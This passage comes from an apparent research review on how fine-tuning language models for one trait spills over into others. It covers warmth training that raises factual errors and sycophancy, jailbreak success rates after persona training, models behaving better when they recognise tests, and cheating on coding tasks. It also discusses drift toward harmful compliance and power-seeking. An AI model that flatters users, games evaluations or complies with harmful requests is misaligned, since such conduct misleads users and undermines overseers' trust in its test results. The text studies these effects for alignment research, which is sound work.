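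The models' views on decision theory also shifted a little. Evidential decision theory judges a choice partly by what it indicates about the world, while causal decision theory considers only its effects. Agreement with the evidential theory fell on all four models, and agreement with the causal theory rose on three. Dhoot and colleagues think this shift fits well with risk aversion. An agent that treats its choice as evidence of what many copies of itself will do may see one gamble as part of a large pool, where the risks average out, and so become less cautious.

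General ability changed little, with average scores on a standard knowledge test staying within 1.5 percentage points of the original models'. The evidence on side effects is weaker because it comes from questions about what the model prefers, and the questionnaire studies found that models' statements about themselves often don't match what they do.

### When spillover helps

Spillover can also help developers. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether rewarding good behaviour in some situations improves behaviour in others (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*). They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and corrigibility (staying open to correction by people). A language model then wrote conversations that each test one trait in one of twelve fields, such as health, law or engineering.

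Each conversation had its own marking criteria. In one example, a user is writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a study the assistant cited earlier. A good answer plainly withdraws the claim, invents no new citations and explains what the real evidence supports.

The researchers replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mix with these conversations. They compared the resulting model with a baseline that had the same starting point and amount of computation but trained only on the standard mix. This is a stronger design than comparing a model with its earlier self, because any drift that the standard training causes should appear in both models and cancel out.

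On new conversations of the same kind, the trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline scored 0.406. The trained model also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking, safety, health and other topics. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

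Two further experiments helped explain the gains. In one, the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the fifteen traits. Scores didn't improve significantly on any of the ten evaluations they checked, whereas the original reward had improved seven. The gains therefore came from what the training rewarded, not just from exposure to difficult conversations.

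In the other, all the added conversations were about health. The model still beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, and most of the gains were significant. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, and its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. A smaller gain on a general test of misalignment, from 0.840 to 0.877, could be due to chance.

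Some of this, such as honesty carrying over from medicine to code, is ordinary generalisation rather than spillover in the strict sense. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that their evaluations may share underlying tendencies with the traits they trained, and regard this as part of their hypothesis. Because they trained all fifteen traits together, the results also can't show which trait improved which behaviour, and the whole experiment would fill only one row of a spillover matrix.

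This training had broad benefits, whereas fifty examples of cooperation made models more willing to cause harm. The marking criteria may explain some of the difference. They describe how an answer can go wrong as well as what it should do, so a model can't score highly for one good quality alone. The experiments also differ in method, scale and model, and nobody has tested which of these matters.

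The training raised the rate of full and partial refusals from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. A model can look safer simply by refusing more often, so the researchers also compared the trained model with the baseline only where both gave a real answer. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. Despite refusing more often, it also scored higher than the baseline on graduate-level science questions and software engineering.

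A model might also score well because it recognises that it is being tested. Sixteen of the evaluations draw on real use of OpenAI's products, which makes them harder to recognise as tests. The trained model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. The smaller gain might mean that the model behaves better when it notices a test, or that these evaluations left less room for improvement.

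The improved behaviour was also harder to undo. Under a system prompt to give bad medical guidance, the baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. The trained model still responded to helpful instructions as well as the baseline did.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice, a known way to cause emergent misalignment. On a set of alignment questions, the score of a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning fell by 0.46, while the score of the model trained on beneficial traits fell by only 0.07. This comparison did not use the matched baseline, so long ordinary reinforcement learning might have given much of the same protection.

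## The case of warmth, accuracy and sycophancy

When a model makes more mistakes after being trained to be warm, the cause may be the warmth itself, something else the example answers taught it, or an effect that almost any further training would have. Researchers have worked harder to separate these possibilities for warmth than for any other trait. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer and then tested how often they got facts wrong.

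### What warmth training did

In this study, a model is warm if its answers lead people to infer good intentions. The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o rewrote 3,667 of the answers to be warmer, with instructions to keep the facts and meaning. The five models then learned from the rewritten answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

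The models then answered questions about trivia, popular misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. When users also said they were sad, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals'. When users included a false belief with their question, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap was 11 points.

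Only about a third of that 11-point gap is sycophancy, because the warm models already made about 7 points more errors when users stated no belief.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, an earlier version of the study, give the loss of accuracy for each model, in percentage points:

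| Model | Plain question | User is sad | User states a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 |

All five models lost accuracy. The loss was worse in only three of them when the user expressed sadness, and in a different but overlapping set of three when the user stated a false belief.

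### Four checks on the cause

Ibrahim and colleagues first checked whether the training had damaged the models' general abilities. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Llama-8B was the exception, losing 8.6 points on the knowledge test. General damage therefore probably doesn't explain why the larger models lost accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because the knowledge test is multiple choice, which leaves little room for a warm reply, whereas the models lost accuracy on questions they answered in their own words.

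Answer length was another possible cause of the higher error rate. The warm models' answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, and error rates were 0.32 points higher for every 100 characters fewer. The 143-character difference therefore explains less than half a point. With length held constant, warmth training still raised the error rate by 6.99 points.

The third check was to train Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Across the test conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This suggests that neither the conversations nor the training procedure was enough to harm accuracy.

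The direction of training matters, since making the models warmer reduced their accuracy and making them colder did not. Colder training didn't reliably improve accuracy either. Llama-70B improved, but Qwen-32B and GPT-4o stayed about the same, so warmth and accuracy are not simply opposite ends of one scale. The study did not measure how training a model to be more accurate or more sycophantic affects its warmth.

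Finally, Ibrahim and colleagues asked for warmth in a system prompt instead of training for it. Accuracy fell less than it had with training, and not in every condition. In the 2025 version, the prompt raised Llama-70B's accuracy by 4.4 points on plain questions, but by only 0.5 points when the user stated a false belief. Qwen-32B's accuracy fell by 4.1 points on plain questions and by 9.3 points when the user stated a false belief. So in both models, the warm prompt increased the accuracy lost to a user's false belief by 4 to 5 points. Damage from training can't explain this increase, because the prompt didn't change the models' weights.

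The loss of accuracy might come from the wording of the instructions, since both the system prompt and the rewriting prompt asked for validation of the user's feelings. A model that learns to validate feelings could easily start validating beliefs too, and a different kind of warmth might not have this effect. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. A prompt that required warmth everywhere cut GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73% to 62%, but the model did best when the prompt asked for warmth on emotional matters and directness on factual ones.

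### The neutral control

The four checks do not include a comparison with a model trained on the same conversations with the original answers. Training on cold answers is not a neutral substitute, because a terse style could improve accuracy a little while the training itself harms it a little. The two effects would then cancel, and cold training would look harmless.

Shi and colleagues ran the missing comparison on three models of about 8 billion parameters, using 15,870 ShareGPT conversations. On the trivia, misconception and medical questions that both studies used, accuracy fell by an average of about 6 points whether the models were trained on warm answers or the original ones.

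Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between long chats and single factual questions. They also trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks, all with warm answers. Accuracy on the same three sets then fell by less than one point on average.

This is strong evidence that warmth does not cause the errors of small models, but the evidence is weaker for large ones. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold training only on larger models, and used about a tenth as many conversations. Shi and colleagues also made the misconception and medical questions multiple choice, which gives a model less chance to soften an answer until it is wrong. Testing a neutral control on a 70-billion-parameter model, with free-text answers, would do much to settle whether warmth causes errors in large models.

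The new control provides little evidence about sycophancy because the three models already sided with the user on about 95% of the sycophancy questions before any training, so their scores could hardly rise. Results are mixed on an honesty test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. Training on warm answers to the task-like examples lowered honesty by 9 to 23 points in all three models, but in the ShareGPT experiment the warm models were more honest than those trained on the original answers. The test has only 125 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

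The link from warmth to sycophancy is better supported than the link from warmth to factual error, because prompting a model to be warm can be enough to make it more sycophantic.

### Human text or human raters

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why warmth might reduce accuracy. People often soften hard truths to spare someone's feelings, so warm passages in human writing may also be less frank. Alternatively, the people who rate answers for preference training may reward warmth over correctness. All five models had been through post-training, so either explanation could apply to them.

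Researchers could test whether raters cause the link between warmth and sycophancy by giving the same warmth training to one model at several stages of its development. If the base model becomes more sycophantic when it becomes warmer, raters aren't needed to explain the link. If the effect appears only after preference training, raters are the more likely source.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy, though not its response to warmth, at each training stage of three models whose developers had released all the intermediate versions. On opinion questions where 50% would be neutral, the base models took the user's side 71% to 72% of the time. Across three tests and three models, the sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning alone was always at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of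 the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

These results favour human text as the source of sycophancy, but they don't rule out the raters. Much of the SFT data came from other companies' models, which had themselves been through preference training, so the data could have carried raters' preferences. Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred answers in the preference data were more sycophantic than the rejected ones, as measured by a direction in each model's activations. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimising against a reward increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. The evidence on base models is also disputed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an early finding of sycophancy in pretrained models did not replicate on OpenAI's.

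Yang and colleagues also found that the datasets that most strongly activated the sycophancy direction were full of words such as "glad" and "pleased", while the lowest-scoring ones were dry and factual. Warmth and sycophancy may therefore occur together in the training data. The measure may also partly reflect a cheerful tone.

### Agreeable characters

Role-play offers a different kind of evidence, because one model can play many characters. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small models play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model used a standard personality questionnaire to rate how agreeable each character was, then answered 4,950 prompts in which a user gives an opinion and invites agreement.

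In nine models, the more agreeable the character a model played, the more often it agreed with users, with a correlation as high as 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation was negative (−0.48) in the largest model, GPT-OSS 20B, and the smallest model agreed with everything regardless of the character it played.

Yet in all nine of those models, the average character was less sycophantic than the model with no character. Llama 3.1 8B's sycophancy score was 0.36 by default and averaged 0.05 across the characters. A developer who gave this model an agreeable character might therefore see sycophancy fall, even though more agreeable characters tend to be more sycophantic. The correlation compares characters only with one another, while the developer needs a comparison with the default assistant.

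Some of the correlation also follows by definition, because the questionnaire covers conflict avoidance, and a character who avoids conflict will tend to agree when a user asks for agreement. Most of the prompts concern opinions, so the study measures agreement, not factual error.

### Does warmth weaken refusals?

Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models still refused harmful requests. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training makes models easier to jailbreak. As a remedy, they propose rewriting the users' messages to be blunt and sceptical and the assistant's answers to be warm and calming. The low agreeableness in the title is the user's, so this is compatible with the earlier finding that models complied with more harmful requests when their own agreeableness fell.

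These are the percentages of 300 harmful requests that succeeded, for each kind of training data:

| Training data | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.0 | 95.7 | 40.3 | 60.7 |
| Original users, warm answers | 51.7 | 56.3 | 49.0 | 36.0 |
| Blunt users, original answers | 18.0 | 22.3 | 35.7 | 32.3 |
| Blunt users, warm and calming answers | 42.3 | 27.7 | 41.3 | 26.7 |

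Ordinary warmth training didn't consistently weaken safety across the four models. It made two easier to jailbreak and the other two harder. On a second set of harmful prompts, it made only one model less safe.

The last two rows are better evidence for it, because the users' messages are the same and only the answers differ. Warm answers led to more successful jailbreaks than the original answers in three of the four models, even though the rewriting prompt told GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests when needed. That instruction also weakens Cheung and Yang's claim that their safety gains involve no explicit safety guidance. This problem doesn't affect the gains from making only the users blunt, but without a version that leaves both the users' messages and the answers unchanged, it is unclear how much of those gains comes from bluntness.

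Cheung and Yang's scoring adds more doubt. They counted a jailbreak as successful unless the answer contained one of about 30 stock refusal phrases, such as "I cannot". This method would count a friendly refusal with different wording as harmful and a confused apology as safe. Asked how to torture someone, one of their models trained on both rewrites apologized, said it wasn't sure what the user meant, and offered to help if the user explained. Ibrahim and colleagues used an LLM judge that agreed with human raters on about 92% of answers. They also trained their models much more gently, with a learning rate one-twentieth as high for the open-weight models, so both studies' findings could be correct for the models they trained.

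The 2025 version of the warmth study also reports how often models declined ordinary questions, another form of caution. Llama-70B declined 4.5% of the medical questions before warmth training and 0.4% after it, and Llama-8B changed similarly. After cold training, Llama-70B still declined 5.1%. Because the study left refusals out of its medical error rates, some of the warm Llama models' extra errors may come from questions the original models had declined. This could account for at most 4 to 5 percentage points of their medical error rates, and it can't explain the accuracy losses in GPT-4o, which rarely declined medical questions before or after training.

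## Shifts that occur whichever trait is trained

Shi and colleagues' small models lost about as much accuracy after training on ordinary chat answers as after training on warm ones. Without that comparison, warmth would have taken the blame. Any cell of a spillover matrix can mislead in the same way, because it adds together two effects:

S(A→B) = D(B) + E(A→B) + noise

D(B) is the drift in trait B, and E(A→B) is the extra change that comes from targeting A.

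### Two estimates of drift

Hunter and colleagues estimated drift in two ways. For neutral training, they fine-tuned three copies of each model on datasets built like their trait datasets, but without trying to elicit any particular trait. For the column mean, they averaged the SFT spillover onto trait B across all runs that targeted a different trait.

They then used each estimate to forecast individual cells. The column-mean forecast leaves out the run it is forecasting:

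forecast of S(A→B) = mean of S(A′→B) over every elicited trait A′ except A and B

This forecast's rank correlation with the measured SFT spillover was 0.58, compared with 0.34 for neutral training. Squared, 0.58 corresponds to about a third of the variation in the rankings, which is a lot for a forecast that uses no information about trait A.

The two estimates agree on direction for three traits of Qwen3.5-9B, but not on size:

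| Trait | Column mean | Neutral training |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

If an average over 100 answers has a standard error of about 0.1, the standard error of the neutral figures is about 0.12, so only the loss of care for the user clearly exceeds the noise. Across all 24 traits and three models, the two estimates correlate at 0.46. Some of that agreement could be an artefact, because every shift in a column is measured from the same baseline score, and an error in that score would move the whole column and look like drift. But an error of about 0.1 is far too small to explain a column mean of −0.99.

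The column means may be larger because neutral answers are closer to what the model would have written anyway, so training on them changes it less. The means may also include real effects of the chosen traits. Seven of the 24 are malevolent, and a model trained to be spiteful or narcissistic would probably care less about its user. Failed runs on Qwen3.5-9B add to this imbalance, because SFT didn't raise agreeableness, care for animals, or honesty and humility, the traits most likely to have increased care for the user. But even if each of those three runs had increased it by one standard deviation, the mean over 22 runs would still be about −0.72.

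Drift may explain part of the side effects seen when harmless traits are trained. Cooperation training lowered care for the user by 0.52, but the average SFT run on Qwen3.5-9B lowered it by almost twice as much. Cooperation training also raised harmful compliance by 0.84. Drift on that trait was 0.56, so only about 0.3 of the increase would be due to cooperation. These comparisons are rough because the cooperation figures are averages over three models and the drift figures come from one.

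### Back toward the base model

Further training tends to move Qwen3.5-9B's trait scores toward those of its base model. Hunter and colleagues compared the two models' scores on 24 traits before any elicitation. The differences, which come from post-training, correlated with drift at ρ = 0.88. The researchers suggest that almost any fine-tuning undoes some of what post-training put in place. Post-training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, so a model that was losing its post-training would comply with them more often, as Qwen3.5-9B did.

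The pattern could also arise because post-training pushed some traits close to one end of the scale. Almost any disturbance would then move those traits back toward the middle, which is often also toward the base model. Controlling for a trait's starting level reduces the correlation to 0.72, so this effect explains part of the pattern but probably not all of it.

The choice of traits is harder to rule out as an explanation. Post-training usually suppresses spite, power-seeking and narcissism, so experiments that deliberately bring them back will move a model toward its base version on average, even if training does not itself undo post-training. Neutral training avoids this bias, but its shifts correlate at only 0.43 with the difference between the base and post-trained models. With 24 traits, a correlation below about 0.41 could be due to chance, and the 0.43 includes the effect of any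 general movement of scores toward the middle. The evidence for a return toward the base model is therefore strong for trait training on Qwen3.5-9B and weak for neutral training. Such a return also cannot explain drift in Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which has had no post-training.

The idea itself is older. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, called it elasticity and compared a model to springs joined end to end. Pretraining uses far more data than alignment training, so it acts as the stiffer spring. When further training disturbs the model, their theory predicts that

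(size of a dataset) × (change in how well the model fits it) ≈ the same for both datasets

With a thousand times as much pretraining data, the model's fit to the alignment data would change a thousand times as much. Researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples lost that behaviour faster at first, and then levelled off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. Because the second dataset taught the reverse of the first, these experiments can't show that neutral data would have the same effect.

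Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an account that needs no special pull toward pretraining. They split the effect of fine-tuning into a driving force, which depends on what the new data favour, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current state. In a simplified case, at each word,

rebound = p⁻ Σ(q⁻ᵢ)² − p⁺ Σ(q⁺ᵢ)²

Here p⁺ is the probability that the model's answer is aligned, and p⁻ is 1 − p⁺. The q⁺ᵢ are the probabilities of each next word in aligned answers, and the q⁻ᵢ are the same for other answers. A sum of squares is large when a few words have most of the probability. If both sums are 0.5, a model that is aligned 90% of the time has a rebound of −0.4, and one that is aligned 10% of the time has a rebound of +0.4. A model that is usually aligned therefore tends to become less aligned, and one that rarely is tends to become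 more aligned. Data that favour neither kind of answer would supply little driving force, so any change would come mostly from the rebound.

This resembles the pull toward the middle more than a return to the base model. Huang and colleagues also found that models that had lost their alignment relearned it faster than they had first learned it, so some trace of the earlier training remains even when the old behaviour returns.

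*DataShield* (2026) found that harmful and harmless prompts stayed clearly separate in models' activations during harmless fine-tuning, but scores along an internal direction linked to compliance rose. The models could apparently still recognise harmful requests and had become more inclined to comply with them. This fits the rise in harmful compliance in Qwen3.5-9B.

### The model that wrote the answers

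The answers used for fine-tuning also reflect the habits of whoever wrote them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the training examples in the 24-trait study. If the models picked up some of its habits, every row of the matrix would shift in a similar way, and the column mean would include that shift as drift.

Hunter and colleagues tested this on an earlier version of their dataset. They had three guide models answer questions with no instruction to show any trait, then trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each guide's answers. For each trait, they compared the guide's difference from the original Llama with the trained copy's difference from it. The copy trained on Qwen3-8B's answers followed its guide most closely (r = 0.90), followed by the copies trained on answers from GPT-4.1-mini (0.71) and Nemotron-120B (0.38, which they count as no better than chance). Both differences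 subtract the same Llama scores, so errors in those scores would produce some positive correlation even if the guide had no influence. The correlations also show the direction of the shifts but not their size, so a copy can follow its guide closely on every trait and still change only slightly.

Tang and Yen (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Imprinting*, varying the disposition of the model that wrote the training answers while keeping the questions the same. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept risks of harm to people and another to avoid them. Both versions answered ordinary science and technology questions, and the researchers kept one correct answer from each version for every question used. They then trained smaller models on these answers and tested them on decisions in which an agent could reach its goal only by risking harm to people.

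| Trained model | Harm avoided after learning from the harm-avoiding version | Harm avoided after learning from the harm-accepting version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.1% |

Nothing in the training answers was about harm. Much of the effect came from the about 2% of word positions where the two versions would have chosen different next words. Leaving these positions out of training cut the gap to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.5 for Granite, while leaving out as many random positions did not consistently reduce it. The effect remained when another model rewrote the answers, and the rewriting model could add shifts of its own.

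The effect was weaker when the answers came from versions of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, and it nearly vanished on Granite. It also didn't extend consistently to refusing harmful requests. A guide's influence evidently depends on the pair of models and the trait, so the drift in one matrix may not appear in another with a different guide.

### A control that changed the model

The control adapter in *Persona Cartography* changed the model's behaviour, even though its constitution contained an instruction not to vary on any of the Big Five traits. It went through the same character training as the ten Big Five adapters.

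One test measured how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct apologised when a user wrongly disputed what it had said. The control adapter changed this rate almost as much as the adapter that raises agreeableness. Comparing only with the original model could have made the whole change look like an effect of agreeableness. The control adapter also affected how frustrated Gemma-3-27B-IT sounded when a problem had no solution, so the training procedure may account for part of the improvement seen when neuroticism is lowered.

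The paper doesn't establish the cause. The control may not be neutral, because an instruction not to vary may itself teach a particular manner, or some other part of the training may be responsible. By contrast, when Tang and Yen gave their large models control training in the same format but without the safety content, harm avoidance didn't change significantly. A control can be close to neutral, but experimenters have to measure its effects to know whether it is.

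One control run may not be enough. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tracked how likely models were to name particular animals as their favourite while training on data that expressed no such preference. The probabilities rose and fell with no consistent direction, and those that started higher fluctuated more (r = 0.83 for training on maths reasoning and 0.87 for training on number sequences). Some of this correlation is expected, since a probability near zero has little room to fall. Yanagisawa and colleagues advise comparing a trait's changes with those in a run on neutral data rather than treating its starting value as a fixed baseline.

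### Subtracting the column mean

A researcher without neutral runs can still correct for drift by subtracting each matrix column's mean from the cells in that column. Hunter and colleagues do this before looking for groups of traits that move together. If a measured trait was also a target, the mean should exclude the cell where it was the target.

In this invented example, somebody trains four traits and measures two others.

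| Trait raised | Sycophancy, raw | Sycophancy, corrected | Harmful compliance, raw | Harmful compliance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +0.9 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Caution | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Humour | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Formality | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Column mean | +0.5 | | +0.4 | |

In the raw figures, training for warmth appears to increase both sycophancy and harmful compliance. After the correction, most of its effect on compliance disappears, but much of its effect on sycophancy remains. Training for caution appears to have almost no effect on compliance in the raw figures, but after the correction it appears to reduce compliance, because the other three kinds of training raised it much more. Developers still need the raw figures, because users of a model trained for warmth would encounter the full 0.5 increase in harmful compliance, whatever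 its cause.

Subtracting the column mean misleads when most of the chosen traits are related. Suppose the four traits were warmth, kindness, empathy and formality, and training them raised sycophancy by 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The column mean is 0.7, so the corrected effects are +0.2 for each of the three warm traits and −0.6 for formality. The three large effects almost disappear, and formality appears to greatly reduce sycophancy. If neutral training had raised sycophancy by 0.1, subtracting that instead would leave +0.8 for each warm trait and zero for formality. Corrected figures in a column always add up to zero, so a negative one may mean only that the other traits had larger positive effects.

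A run that changes the model more will probably also cause more drift, so subtracting the same average from every run removes too little from strong runs and too much from weak ones. Drift can also differ between models and training methods, so each combination needs its own average. Neutral runs will probably underestimate drift if their data change the model less than the trait data do.

Drift is harder to remove from the model itself than from a table of results. Fine-tuned models share a shift in their internal activations, and *Persona Cartography* looked for a similar shift in the weights. One direction cleanly separated the original Llama model from all ten trait adapters, so it might reflect the bias of the training procedure. But when the researchers moved the adapters along that direction to try to improve them, the adapters stopped producing their traits.

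## Whether the effect is equal in both directions

Raising trait A may move trait B by a different amount than raising B moves A, even after correcting for drift. If the two amounts are equal, the spillover is symmetric, and a developer could measure one direction and infer the other.

### What different theories predict

If spillover is proportional to the correlation between two traits, or depends on the angle between their steering vectors, it should be equal in both directions, because the correlation and the angle are the same in either order. The measured spillover can still differ in scale, because a test that is twice as sensitive as the other will record twice as much.

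Training in small steps also tends to be symmetric. Fine-tuning on an example u moves the weights in the direction that makes u more likely. The effect on another example v is approximately

change in log p(v) ≈ η ∇log p(u) · ∇log p(v)

Here η is the step size, and each gradient ∇ lists how strongly the log-probability depends on each weight. Swapping u and v leaves the product unchanged. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves this symmetry for a single step, up to a small error.

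The symmetry can fail in real training, which takes many steps. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, trained models on one example at a time and measured the effect on every other example. The effects were nearly symmetric in a small image classifier but not in Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. Phi-3's asymmetries also didn't follow logic. Training on "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" made it no more likely to conclude that A is bigger than C than that C is bigger than A. It did much better when the same facts were in the prompt.

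If a model instead infers what sort of character is speaking, as the persona selection model proposes, the effect in each direction depends on how common each trait is. Suppose a model has learned about 1,000 characters, of whom 100 are cruel, 300 are rude and 90 are both. Learning that a character is cruel raises the probability of rudeness from 0.3 to 0.9, because 90 of the 100 cruel characters are rude. Learning that a character is rude raises the probability of cruelty only from 0.1 to 0.3, because 90 of the 300 rude characters are cruel.

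Warmth and sycophancy may overlap in a similar way. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) plots the activations for examples designed to show only one of the two traits. Very few of the examples are warm without being sycophantic, so a model trained on such examples to be warm would learn sycophancy too.

Unequal effects that come from base rates are still compatible with a correlation. In the example, cruelty and rudeness have a correlation of 0.44. Making cruelty certain raises it by 3.0 standard deviations and raises rudeness by 1.31. Making rudeness certain raises it by 1.53 standard deviations and raises cruelty by 0.67. In both directions, the other trait moves 0.44 times as far as the target. Unequal effects are therefore weak evidence against the idea that spillover follows correlations. Effects with opposite signs are much stronger evidence against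 it, because if cruelty makes rudeness more likely, rudeness must also make cruelty more likely.

### Forecasting each cell from its mirror image

Hunter and colleagues tested symmetry by forecasting S(A→B) from runs that targeted B:

- If raising B raised A, they forecast that raising A would raise B by the same amount.
- If raising B lowered A, they looked for a run that lowered B, took its effect on A and reversed the sign. They had such runs only for SFT, and only for seven traits.
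- If there was no such run, they used S(B→A) unchanged.

The forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the measured spillover for GRPO, but only 0.18 for SFT. They therefore accounted for about 31% of the variation in the rankings for GRPO and 3% for SFT.

A developer testing for safety might want to know which of a hundred harmless traits would make a model more power-seeking if trained. If spillover were symmetric, they could train one power-seeking model, see which harmless traits increased, and avoid training for those. With SFT, this shortcut would miss many of the risky traits and flag many safe ones. With GRPO, it could help the developer decide which traits to test first, but it couldn't show that a trait is safe.

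Drift probably explains only part of the asymmetry in SFT. It accounts for about a third of the variation in SFT spillover. If the rest were perfectly symmetric, and drift in A were unrelated to drift in B, mirrored cells would correlate at about 0.66. Noise would have to make up nearly half of all the variation to lower that correlation to 0.18, but the three models' SFT results agree too closely for noise to be that large.

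The small-step argument suggests another reason. GRPO raises J_A, the judge's average score for trait A, and the experimenter then measures J_B, the same judge's average score for B. To a first approximation, the effect is η ∇J_A · ∇J_B in both directions. SFT instead raises L_A, the log-likelihood of written examples of trait A, while the experimenter still measures the judge's scores for the model's own answers:

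- effect of A on B ≈ η ∇L_A · ∇J_B
- effect of B on A ≈ η ∇L_B · ∇J_A

These two products need not be equal. The explanation is untested, and the approximation may be poor for GRPO runs of up to 15 steps. The halo effect could also make GRPO look more symmetric, because a judge that confuses two traits will reward either one when it is meant to reward the other.

### Pairs with unequal effects

SFT for honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but SFT for narcissism lowered honesty-humility by only 0.08, which is within the noise. SFT for power-seeking also left honesty-humility almost unchanged (−0.04). The −0.59 comes from two models because the honesty-humility run failed on Qwen3.5-9B, while the −0.08 comes from three. A fairer comparison would use only the two models in which both runs succeeded.

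Training a model to be spiteful tends to raise its other dark traits, but training those traits raises spitefulness little or not at all. Spitefulness training increased harmful compliance and punitiveness, and it raised power-seeking by 0.43. Power-seeking training raised spitefulness by only 0.12, and training for narcissism and resource acquisition lowered it by 0.05 and 0.17. Virtue ethics training did raise spitefulness, so the test can detect an increase. One possible reason for the asymmetry is that spiteful characters in fiction often want power, while many ambitious characters bear no grudges.

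The evidence that the effect differs by direction is stronger for honesty and narcissism than for spitefulness and power-seeking. If each cell has a standard error of 0.14, the smallest difference between directions that can be detected reliably is about 0.55 in one model and 0.32 averaged over three. The two directions differ by 0.31 for spitefulness and power-seeking, just below the three-model threshold, and by 0.51 for honesty and narcissism, above that pair's threshold of about 0.36. These thresholds ignore the randomness of training, so the true ones are higher.

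Sarcasm training also raised misalignment more than misalignment training raised sarcasm. However, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that misalignment training amplified internal features for a mocking tone in all four models tested.

When steering towards either of two behaviours changes the other, the two effects can differ in sign as well as size. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and found usable steering vectors for 47 to 52 of them in each model. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When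 the prompts were repeatedly split in half at random, both signs appeared in both halves at least 95% of the time.

A correlation, an angle or the simple base-rate account does not easily explain these pairs. Overall, the angle between two steering vectors predicted side effects poorly, explaining at most 23% of their variation. In *PERSONA*, for example, the vectors for nervousness and carelessness correlate at 0.60, but steering that raised nervousness by 83.8 points raised carelessness by only 15.4.

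A steering vector may also affect more than the behaviour it is named after. In the matrix that Ong and colleagues measured, a single trade-off, between elaborate and terse answers, accounts for about 64% of the variation. If the vector for disclosing uncertainty also makes answers shorter, that alone could reduce thoroughness.

### What can look like asymmetry

Some apparent asymmetries come from the scores or the design of the experiment.

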